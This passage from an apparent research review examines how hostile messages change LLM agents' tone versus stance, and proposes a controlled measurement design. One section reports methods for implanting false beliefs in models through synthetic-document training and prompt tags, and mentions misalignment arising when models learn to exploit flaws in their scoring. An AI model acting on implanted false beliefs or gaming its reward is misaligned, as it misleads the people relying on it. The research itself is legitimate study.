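Toxicity spread mainly through the original messages. Adding the summary to the message an agent was answering raised the average increase only from 0.166 to 0.168. The summary alone had a small average effect, but the effect was much larger on the second measure. The two measures should be close when every summary is below the threshold, and they roughly are when agents read both texts. Because they differ so much for summaries alone, the size of that effect remains uncertain.

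The paper recommends cleaning messages before summarising them, because a summary may preserve their hostility in words that no filter detects. This is sensible advice, and the best results in the table support it. But cleaning the messages also removed toxic text that the next agent would have read directly. Part of its advantage over rewriting summaries may come from removing that text, rather than from cleaning before the summary was written.

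A second test, with Llama 3.1 8B, compared other remedies. Without any remedy, toxicity rose by 0.130. Filtering each agent's output reduced the increase to 0.061, and so did training the model to prefer the calmer of two replies. Cleaning the discussion reduced it to 0.031, and cleaning both the discussion and the memory reduced it to 0.011. Adding the preference training to both kinds of cleaning reduced it to 0.006. The increase after a clean summary, without any remedy, was 0.015, about a tenth of the figure for GPT-4o mini, so memory laundering may depend heavily on the model.

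These figures all measure toxicity, so they do not show that memory carries a changed stance. In principle, memory could carry a stance more easily than toxicity. A toxicity filter would not block the summary "Most participants now want to ban private cars", and a target that read it in a new conversation might conform to the majority it describes.

### Adaptation on Moltbook

If Moltbook agents' memories carried much influence from one day to the next, their posts might gradually adapt to the network. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such adaptation using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They took windows of, for example, ten consecutive posts by the same agent and identified the 30% with the most favourable votes and the 30% with the least. They then asked whether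 the agent's next window was closer to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{top}} &= \mathrm{dist}(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{dist}(c_{\text{curr}}, c_{\text{top}})\\
\Delta_{\text{bot}} &= \mathrm{dist}(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{bot}}) - \mathrm{dist}(c_{\text{curr}}, c_{\text{bot}})\\
\text{Net Progress} &= \Delta_{\text{bot}} - \Delta_{\text{top}}
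\end{aligned}$$

Each *c* is the average embedding of a group of posts. Suppose the distance to the popular posts falls from 0.20 to 0.17 and the distance to the unpopular ones rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Net Progress is then 0.02 − (−0.03) = 0.05, which would suggest that the agent had followed the votes.

An agent's posts change for many reasons, so a single positive Net Progress value could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues therefore shuffled the vote scores among the posts in each window and recalculated Net Progress. This permutation baseline keeps the posts and their order but removes any link to the votes. The real values centred near zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones, so the agents showed no general tendency to write more of what had been popular.

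Commenting on a post had no detectable effect on an agent's later posts either. Li and colleagues compared up to about 20 of an agent's posts before and after it commented, to see whether the later ones were more similar to the post it had commented on. On average they were not, and the results were similar when they used random posts from the same day instead. Agents' content did drift a little between the first and second halves of their posting histories, but not in a common direction.

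The embeddings mostly reflect subject and wording, so this inertia is not direct evidence about stance. "Cities should ban private cars" and "Cities should not ban private cars" would probably have similar embeddings, so an agent could reverse its position and appear not to have moved. An agent that posts only about software would also appear unchanged, even if it expressed a new view on cars when asked directly. Averages can also hide influence if some agents move towards the posts they answer and others move away.

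An agent's content may stay steady because the program loads the same persona file at each session, while votes and other agents' posts can affect later writing only if they enter the context or memory. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent's content depends mainly on its model or initial prompt.

### Change through training

Training can change a model's answers even in a fresh conversation. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deep such changes go, using 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared these models with one that only read the claim in its prompt, using the most convincing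 of 20 prompts.

Models given a false claim in the prompt and models trained on it both used the claim when they wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, even though the questions did not mention it. When the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue with them for four turns, the prompted models often abandoned the claim and the trained ones mostly kept it. Testing only whether models used the claim in other tasks would therefore have made a prompted claim look like a deep belief.

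Training was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law met one mark of depth by using the law in physics problems, but failed another by identifying the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. A standard probe generally classified the false claims as true in both the prompted and the trained models, so its results didn't distinguish the two methods. A stricter probe, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. A probe that detects a falsehood may be responding to the unusual style of the artificial documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim.

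A later method combines training with prompting. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. They then put a new claim in the tag and measured how often the model acted on it without naming the prompt as its source. This rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. In other tests, the original model often went along with the claims but nearly always mentioned the prompt, so its low rate doesn't mean that it rejected them.

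Beliefs that depended on a claim in the prompt gave way more often than directly trained ones when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The training also included ordinary questions with an empty tag or no tag, so that the model would keep its usual answers when no claim was present. A belief that seems deep may therefore not last, since the model can treat a claim as its own knowledge and lose it as soon as someone deletes a line from the prompt.

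Models do not always act on beliefs they were trained to hold. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated the trained belief when asked directly but often failed to use it in other tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that such training did not protect models against a broader misalignment that can develop when they learn to exploit flaws in their scoring.

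Most of this research concerns facts. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test values or connected systems of belief, and whether cities should ban cars is largely a question of values. A provocative post is also very different from a training set. It could affect a model's weights only if a developer trained the model on text from the network, where it would be one document among many.

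### Whether a stated position predicts conduct

Even if an agent's answer to a survey question lasts, it may be a poor guide to what the agent does. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rate statements such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" from 1 to 5, and to answer nine questions about how easily others sway them. They then paired the agents for a conversation and had another model score the final level of agreement, also from 1 to 5.

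In the detailed tests with Qwen2.5-7B, agents agreed less when their ratings were further apart. But pairs at opposite ends of the scale still averaged between 3.5 and 3.7 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Mooney and colleagues estimated how much disagreement to expect by reversing the scores of pairs with identical ratings, so that a 5 became a 1 and a 4 became a 2, which gave an average of about 1.8. This method is debatable, since polite people with opposite views often look for common ground, but open disagreement was still very rare.

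The agents' self-described openness was also a poor guide. More open agents agreed more across all pairs, but among pairs with directly opposed positions, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness produced more agreement than two agents that both described themselves as stubborn.

Two agents that strongly disliked something also agreed less than two that strongly liked it. Mooney and colleagues treat this as incoherence in the agents, but the scoring model could also have misread the negative tone of a shared complaint as disagreement. All seven small open models in the study passed the two basic tests of whether agreement fell as positions diverged and rose with openness. None passed the tests for suppressed disagreement or for whether agents agreed as much when they shared a dislike as when they shared a like.

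In the car example, a target may therefore rate a ban 5 out of 5 and still sound agreeable when it talks to a committed driver. Mooney and colleagues measured agreement in conversation, which is a more limited kind of conduct than, say, a vote on closing a street to cars.

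## How to measure tone and stance separately

Most of the experiments so far lack a comparison that would help explain their results, such as a run without extremists or a calm version of a hostile message. The design below combines these comparisons in one test. Its example proposition is "Cities should ban private cars", though a real study would need dozens. The basic unit is a pair of one target agent and one question.

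### Baseline answers

The researchers first ask each target the question several times, in separate conversations containing only its persona and the question. The target answers on a scale from −3 (strongly against a ban) to +3 (strongly for it). Its most common answer becomes its starting answer, and the spread of the answers shows how much they vary by chance. The researchers leave out pairs that start at the provocateur's end of the scale, since those can't move any closer to it. The provocateur argues for the proposition on half of the questions and against it on the other half, so that a general habit of agreeing with propositions doesn't look like influence.

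The model's settings should stay the same throughout. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and raised its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0 to 1. The share of answers that changed on reconsidering rose from 39% to 47%, while strict conformity stayed between 26% and 29%. Counting every changed answer as influence would have included some changes caused by the extra randomness.

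### Matched conditions

The researchers then put the starting answer into a conversation and continue that conversation in five different ways. Each version ends with the same neutral request to answer the question again.

| Condition | What the target reads before it answers again | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking only | Nothing new | Reconsideration instability |
| Neutral filler | Irrelevant text of the same length | The effect of any extra text |
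| Calm argument | Reasons for a ban, politely worded | The effect of the argument |
| Hostility alone | A demand for a ban, with insults but no reasons | The effect of a hostile demand |
| Hostile argument | The same reasons, with insults | The effect of both together |

Re-asking more than once before the provocation helps. Suppose a target changes its answer at random 30% of the time. The chance that it keeps its answer in one re-ask and then changes it after the provocation is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and that change might look like influence. With three re-asks, the chance falls to 0.7³ × 0.3, or about 10%.

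In one test, Qian replaced the other agent's argument with filler, a neutral procedural sentence repeated until it was about as long as the argument, and left the rest of the input unchanged. The calm argument needs similar filler because the insults make the hostile one longer. Before the test, people should rate all the messages for hostility and for the strength of their reasons. The calm and hostile arguments should differ only in hostility, unlike the incinerator appeals, where the facts changed along with the tone.

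The hostile demand has to state a position, or the target would have nothing to adopt. It could therefore influence the target through conformity or sycophancy as well as through its tone. A sixth condition, a calm demand without reasons, would separate the effect of tone from the other two.

### Separate labels for tone and stance

In this design, the target's number measures its stance directly, so a judge, either a person or a model, only has to label the tone of its reply. Studies of posts or free conversation also need a judge for stance, and that judge should answer a separate question from the one about tone.

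In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label more than 4,000 tweets in two separate rounds. In the first, annotators read a tweet together with a topic, such as the legalisation of abortion, and judged whether the author supported or opposed it. In the second, a few months later, annotators saw only the tweet and answered the question "What kind of language is the speaker using?"

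Even a perfect sentiment classifier is a poor substitute for a measure of stance. Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment could predict stance if every sentiment label were correct. For each topic, they used whichever rule worked better, "positive means for" or "positive means against". They scored the results from 0 to 100 with the F-score, which combines the share of a method's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaged over five topics, sentiment scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the topic's most common stance and 58.0 for a simple program trained on the wording of the tweets. On climate change, sentiment did worse than guessing (34.3 against 42.1).

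A stance judge also needs to be able to answer "can't tell". About a quarter of the tweets were neither for nor against, but annotators found clear evidence of a neutral author in fewer than 1% of all the tweets. In the simulated Brexit discussion, 81% of ordinary agents ended up writing posts with no clear stance, but those agents weren't necessarily neutral.

### Choosing a stance judge

Burnham compares three kinds of program for labelling stance. A supervised classifier learns from hand-labelled texts on the topic, ideally at least 1,000 to 2,000. An entailment classifier, which needs no training on the topic, estimates whether a text implies a hypothesis such as "The author of this text supports Trump". A generative model such as GPT-4 follows instructions in plain language. In Burnham's tests on texts about Trump, GPT-4 labelled about 89% correctly with a standard prompt, and the best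 entailment classifier labelled 83% correctly.

Stance is harder to label when a text doesn't name its subject. Burnham's human coders disagreed on 34.0% of the texts that did not mention Trump and 19.5% of those that did. Replies in a quarrel often leave the subject out. In a quarrel about cars, for example, the target might reply, "You're right, and you should be ashamed of yourself." To label the stance of that reply, the judge needs to know what the target was answering. The original message would also reveal whether it was hostile, so the researchers could instead give the judge the proposition and a neutral summary of the message's claim.

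Model judges may also use tone as a shortcut. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label positive texts as support and negative ones as opposition. Their measure of this bias uses recall, the share of the true cases of a label that the judge finds:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s}\mathrm{SD}_k\,(r_{s,k})$$

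Here $r_{s,k}$ is the recall for stance *k* among texts with sentiment *s* (positive, neutral or negative), and SD is the standard deviation across the stances. For example, if a judge correctly identifies 95% of the opponents, 60% of the supporters and 70% of the neutral authors among negative texts, the standard deviation is 14.7 points. A judge with equal recall for every stance would score 0.

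When Li and colleagues told the models that sentiment was a misleading cue, the bias increased in four of six comparisons. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that prompting doesn't solve the problem. Giving GPT-3.5 four worked examples with reasoning reduced its bias on all three data sets, in one case from 28.7 to 16.3, but the same examples increased Llama 2's bias on two of the three. Both models are obsolete, and newer ones may do better, but the check is easy to repeat. It requires texts that combine each tone with each stance, like the four replies to the car post.

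The judge shouldn't see the target's persona either. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) found that several older models associated some political and social issues with particular social groups when labelling stance.

### Validating the judge

Burnham recommends checking the labels against a hand-labelled sample, repeating the task with synonymous prompts, and comparing the results with those from a differently built model. His entailment classifier's correlation with the correct labels ranged only from 0.62 to 0.66 across nine wordings of the hypothesis about Trump, so the wording mattered little.

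The sample should come from the texts the study will label. He et al. tested five models on Reddit posts that people had labelled for stance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.70 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.94 for GPT-5 mini. These results are good, but they come from posts by real users, and the study itself labels posts by simulated ones. Simulated agents may hedge more or use more formulaic language, and either could change the judge's accuracy.

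Qian's study of debating agents comes closer to what this design requires. Its judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated how much agreement each reply expressed and did not see the tone instruction, the agent's identity or the agent's own label. The judge also came from a different model family than any of the debaters. Models in one family probably share much of their training, so a judge from the target's family may misread a text the same way the target does. If they gave the same label, that would then be weak evidence that it is right. Qian did not test whether a judge from the same family would do worse.

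To check the judge, Qian sampled 50 replies. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the first on 44 of them, and Qian agreed with the first on 43. With only 50 replies, Qian's 86% agreement is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 93%. Qian also seems to have reviewed the judge's labels rather than labelling the replies independently, which could have raised the agreement. A larger check would have people label several hundred replies before seeing the judge's answers, and would report errors separately for hostile and calm replies.

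### Asking outside the exchange

The target's reply to the provocateur is poor evidence of its position. In Qian's debates, agents labelled 71% to 96% of their replies "strongly agree" when told to be friendly, and only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet the agents' final answers to the original question matched their initial ones in at least 92% of comparisons. Anyone who measured only stated agreement would have greatly overestimated how much the agents' positions changed.

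Researchers should therefore ask the target the question in a separate call and leave both the question and the answer out of the continuing conversation. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure with 2,832 people, who discussed a topic in groups of four. Before and after the discussion, each person rated the proposition privately on a separate web page. The ratings were private because people may publicly express a socially desirable position that they don't hold. The provocation is still in the target's context during the separate call, so the target's private answer shows only an immediate effect.

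For the retest, the researchers start a new session that loads only the carrier they want to study, such as the target's memory file. They also run a session without that file, which should reproduce the baseline answers. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the model version.

Removing the provocateur is not enough to test whether each agent would keep a changed position on its own. He et al. withdrew their 80 advocates from the simulated abortion discussion partway through its 50 rounds. The advocates' side ended only 1 percentage point higher than it would have without them when they left after round 10, and 5.5 points higher when they left after round 30. But the ordinary agents continued to read one another's posts, including posts by agents that had already changed sides, so the result shows only that a group can sustain a change.

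### Signed positions and extremity

A position and its extremity need separate scores. Let *x* be the target's answer without the provocation, *y* its answer afterwards, and *g* the provocateur's side (+1 for a ban, −1 against). Then

$$\text{shift} = g\,(y - x) \qquad\qquad \text{change in extremity} = |y| - |x|$$

The signed scale matters because a target can move towards an extremist and become more moderate. In the table, the provocateur supports a ban.

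| Answer without provocation | Answer afterwards | Shift towards the provocateur | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| −3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | +2 |
| −2 | +2 | +4 | 0 |

Only the first target has moved towards the provocateur and become more extreme, while the third has become more extreme by reacting against it. Averaging the raw answers could hide both kinds of change, since a group split evenly between −3 and +3 has the same average as one in which every agent answers 0.

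In group experiments, the averages should exclude the provocateurs, whose own answers raised EXAM's drift figures. In the comparison run, researchers should replace the provocateurs with ordinary agents and exclude those replacements too, so that both averages cover the same agents.

### The quantities

Let *S* be the set of pairs whose answer stays the same on re-asking. For each condition *c*, let $M_c$ be the number of pairs in *S* that move towards the provocateur's position, and let $N_c$ be the share of all replies that are negative. The main quantities are

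$$\begin{aligned}
\text{tone effect} &= N_{\text{hostile argument}} - N_{\text{calm argument}}\\[4pt]
\text{adoption rate} &= \frac{M_c}{|S|}\\[4pt]
\text{hostility effect} &= \frac{M_{\text{hostile argument}} - M_{\text{calm argument}}}{|S|}\\[4pt]
\text{retention} &= \frac{\text{pairs still moved at retest}}{M_{\text{hostile argument}}}
\end{aligned}$$

The researchers measure the effects of tone and hostility by comparing messages that make the same argument. But the adoption rate still includes some shifts that happen by chance, so they should compare it with the rate after neutral filler.

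### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the researchers test 1,000 pairs, and in 120 of them the answer changes when the question is asked again. Of the 880 stable pairs, 132 move towards the provocateur after the hostile argument, 123 after the calm argument and 18 after hostility alone. Replies are negative 10% of the time after the calm argument and 45% of the time after the hostile one. In a new session with memory, 44 of the 132 pairs still have the new answer.

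| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Tone effect | 45% − 10% | 35 points |
| Adoption after the hostile argument | 132 / 880 | 15.0% |
| Adoption after the calm argument | 123 / 880 | 14.0% |
| Adoption after hostility alone | 18 / 880 | 2.0% |
| Hostility effect | (132 − 123) / 880 | 1.0 point |
| Retention | 44 / 132 | 33.3% |

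Hostility has a large effect on the tone of the replies and almost none on the targets' positions. The argument causes most of the change in position, since its calm version moves nearly as many pairs as its hostile one. A study that used sentiment as a proxy for stance might report that hostility shifts opinions by 35 points, when it shifts them by about 1.

Even the 2% after hostility alone may not be due to hostility. If neutral filler also moved 15 of the stable pairs, only three of the 18 would need another explanation.

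The 1-point hostility effect could also be chance. Its uncertainty depends on how many pairs moved after both arguments. If 60 did, 72 moved only after the hostile argument and 63 only after the calm one. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −1.6 to +3.6 points, so hostility could have made the argument slightly less persuasive. If all 123 pairs that moved after the calm argument also moved after the hostile one, the interval would be much narrower, from about 0.4 to 1.7 points. Researchers should therefore report how many pairs moved after both arguments, as well as the total for each.

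One-third of the pairs that moved after the hostile argument kept their new answer, which is 5% of all the stable pairs. Some of the 88 that went back may have moved by chance, so their return doesn't necessarily show that the argument's effect wore off. The researchers should also retest the pairs in the calm and filler conditions, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether hostility made the change more or less durable.

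### Agents that are not independent

The confidence intervals above treat the 880 pairs as independent, which they are not. If five agents answer the same question, an unusually persuasive argument may move all five. A standard correction estimates how many independent observations the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of observations, *m* is the average number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Suppose the 880 stable pairs come from 200 questions, or 4.4 per question, and ρ is 0.3. They then provide about as much information as 436 independent pairs, and the interval around the 15% adoption rate widens from 12.6–17.4% to about 11.6–18.4%.

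Hao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions. They draw questions at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original data, keep all the agents' answers to each, and recalculate the result. They do this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For their strict conformity rate of 29.3%, the interval runs from 27.5% to 31.2%, slightly wider than the 27.7% to 30.9% they would get by treating every pair as independent. Qian also treats questions as the independent units, so the 7,797 replies in his study count as only 50 independent units.

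The problem is much worse when agents interact for several rounds. One agent's early change can affect every agent that reads its output, so the independent unit is the whole run. EXAM's published averages come from three runs with, in most cases, 99 ordinary agents each. If ρ were only 0.1, those 297 agents would provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. Adding runs is therefore far more useful than adding agents.

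### Scale drift and persona compliance

A target's rating can change because it uses the scale differently. After reading that all drivers are murderers, a target might lower its rating of support for a ban from +3 to +2 because the same position now seems moderate by comparison. To detect this, researchers can ask the target to rate a fixed example, such as a mayor who wants to close the city centre to cars on Sundays, on the same scale before and after the provocation. If the mayor's rating moves too, at least part of the change comes from how the target uses the scale. Researchers can also ask for a concrete choice, such as whether to approve a particular road closure, which depends less on how the target interprets scale labels like "strongly".

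The judge's scoring can drift too, for instance if a company updates the model during the study. Burnham warns that researchers can't archive proprietary models, but they can have the judge score the same set of replies at the start and end of the study. They should also mix the conditions together when submitting replies, so that a change in the judge affects every condition equally.

An agent may not adopt the stance in its persona, which can distort the results in either direction. He and colleagues compared their agents' first posts with the assigned stances and obtained an F-score of 0.68 out of 1, against 0.39 for a baseline. Many agents still started with a different stance from the one assigned, so the design starts from the target's own answers.

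An agent may also follow its persona too closely, for instance if the prompt calls it stubborn or easily led. The researchers should keep the persona the same in every condition, then repeat the test without any lines about stubbornness or openness. If the adoption rate changes sharply, the original rate mostly reflected how they described the character.
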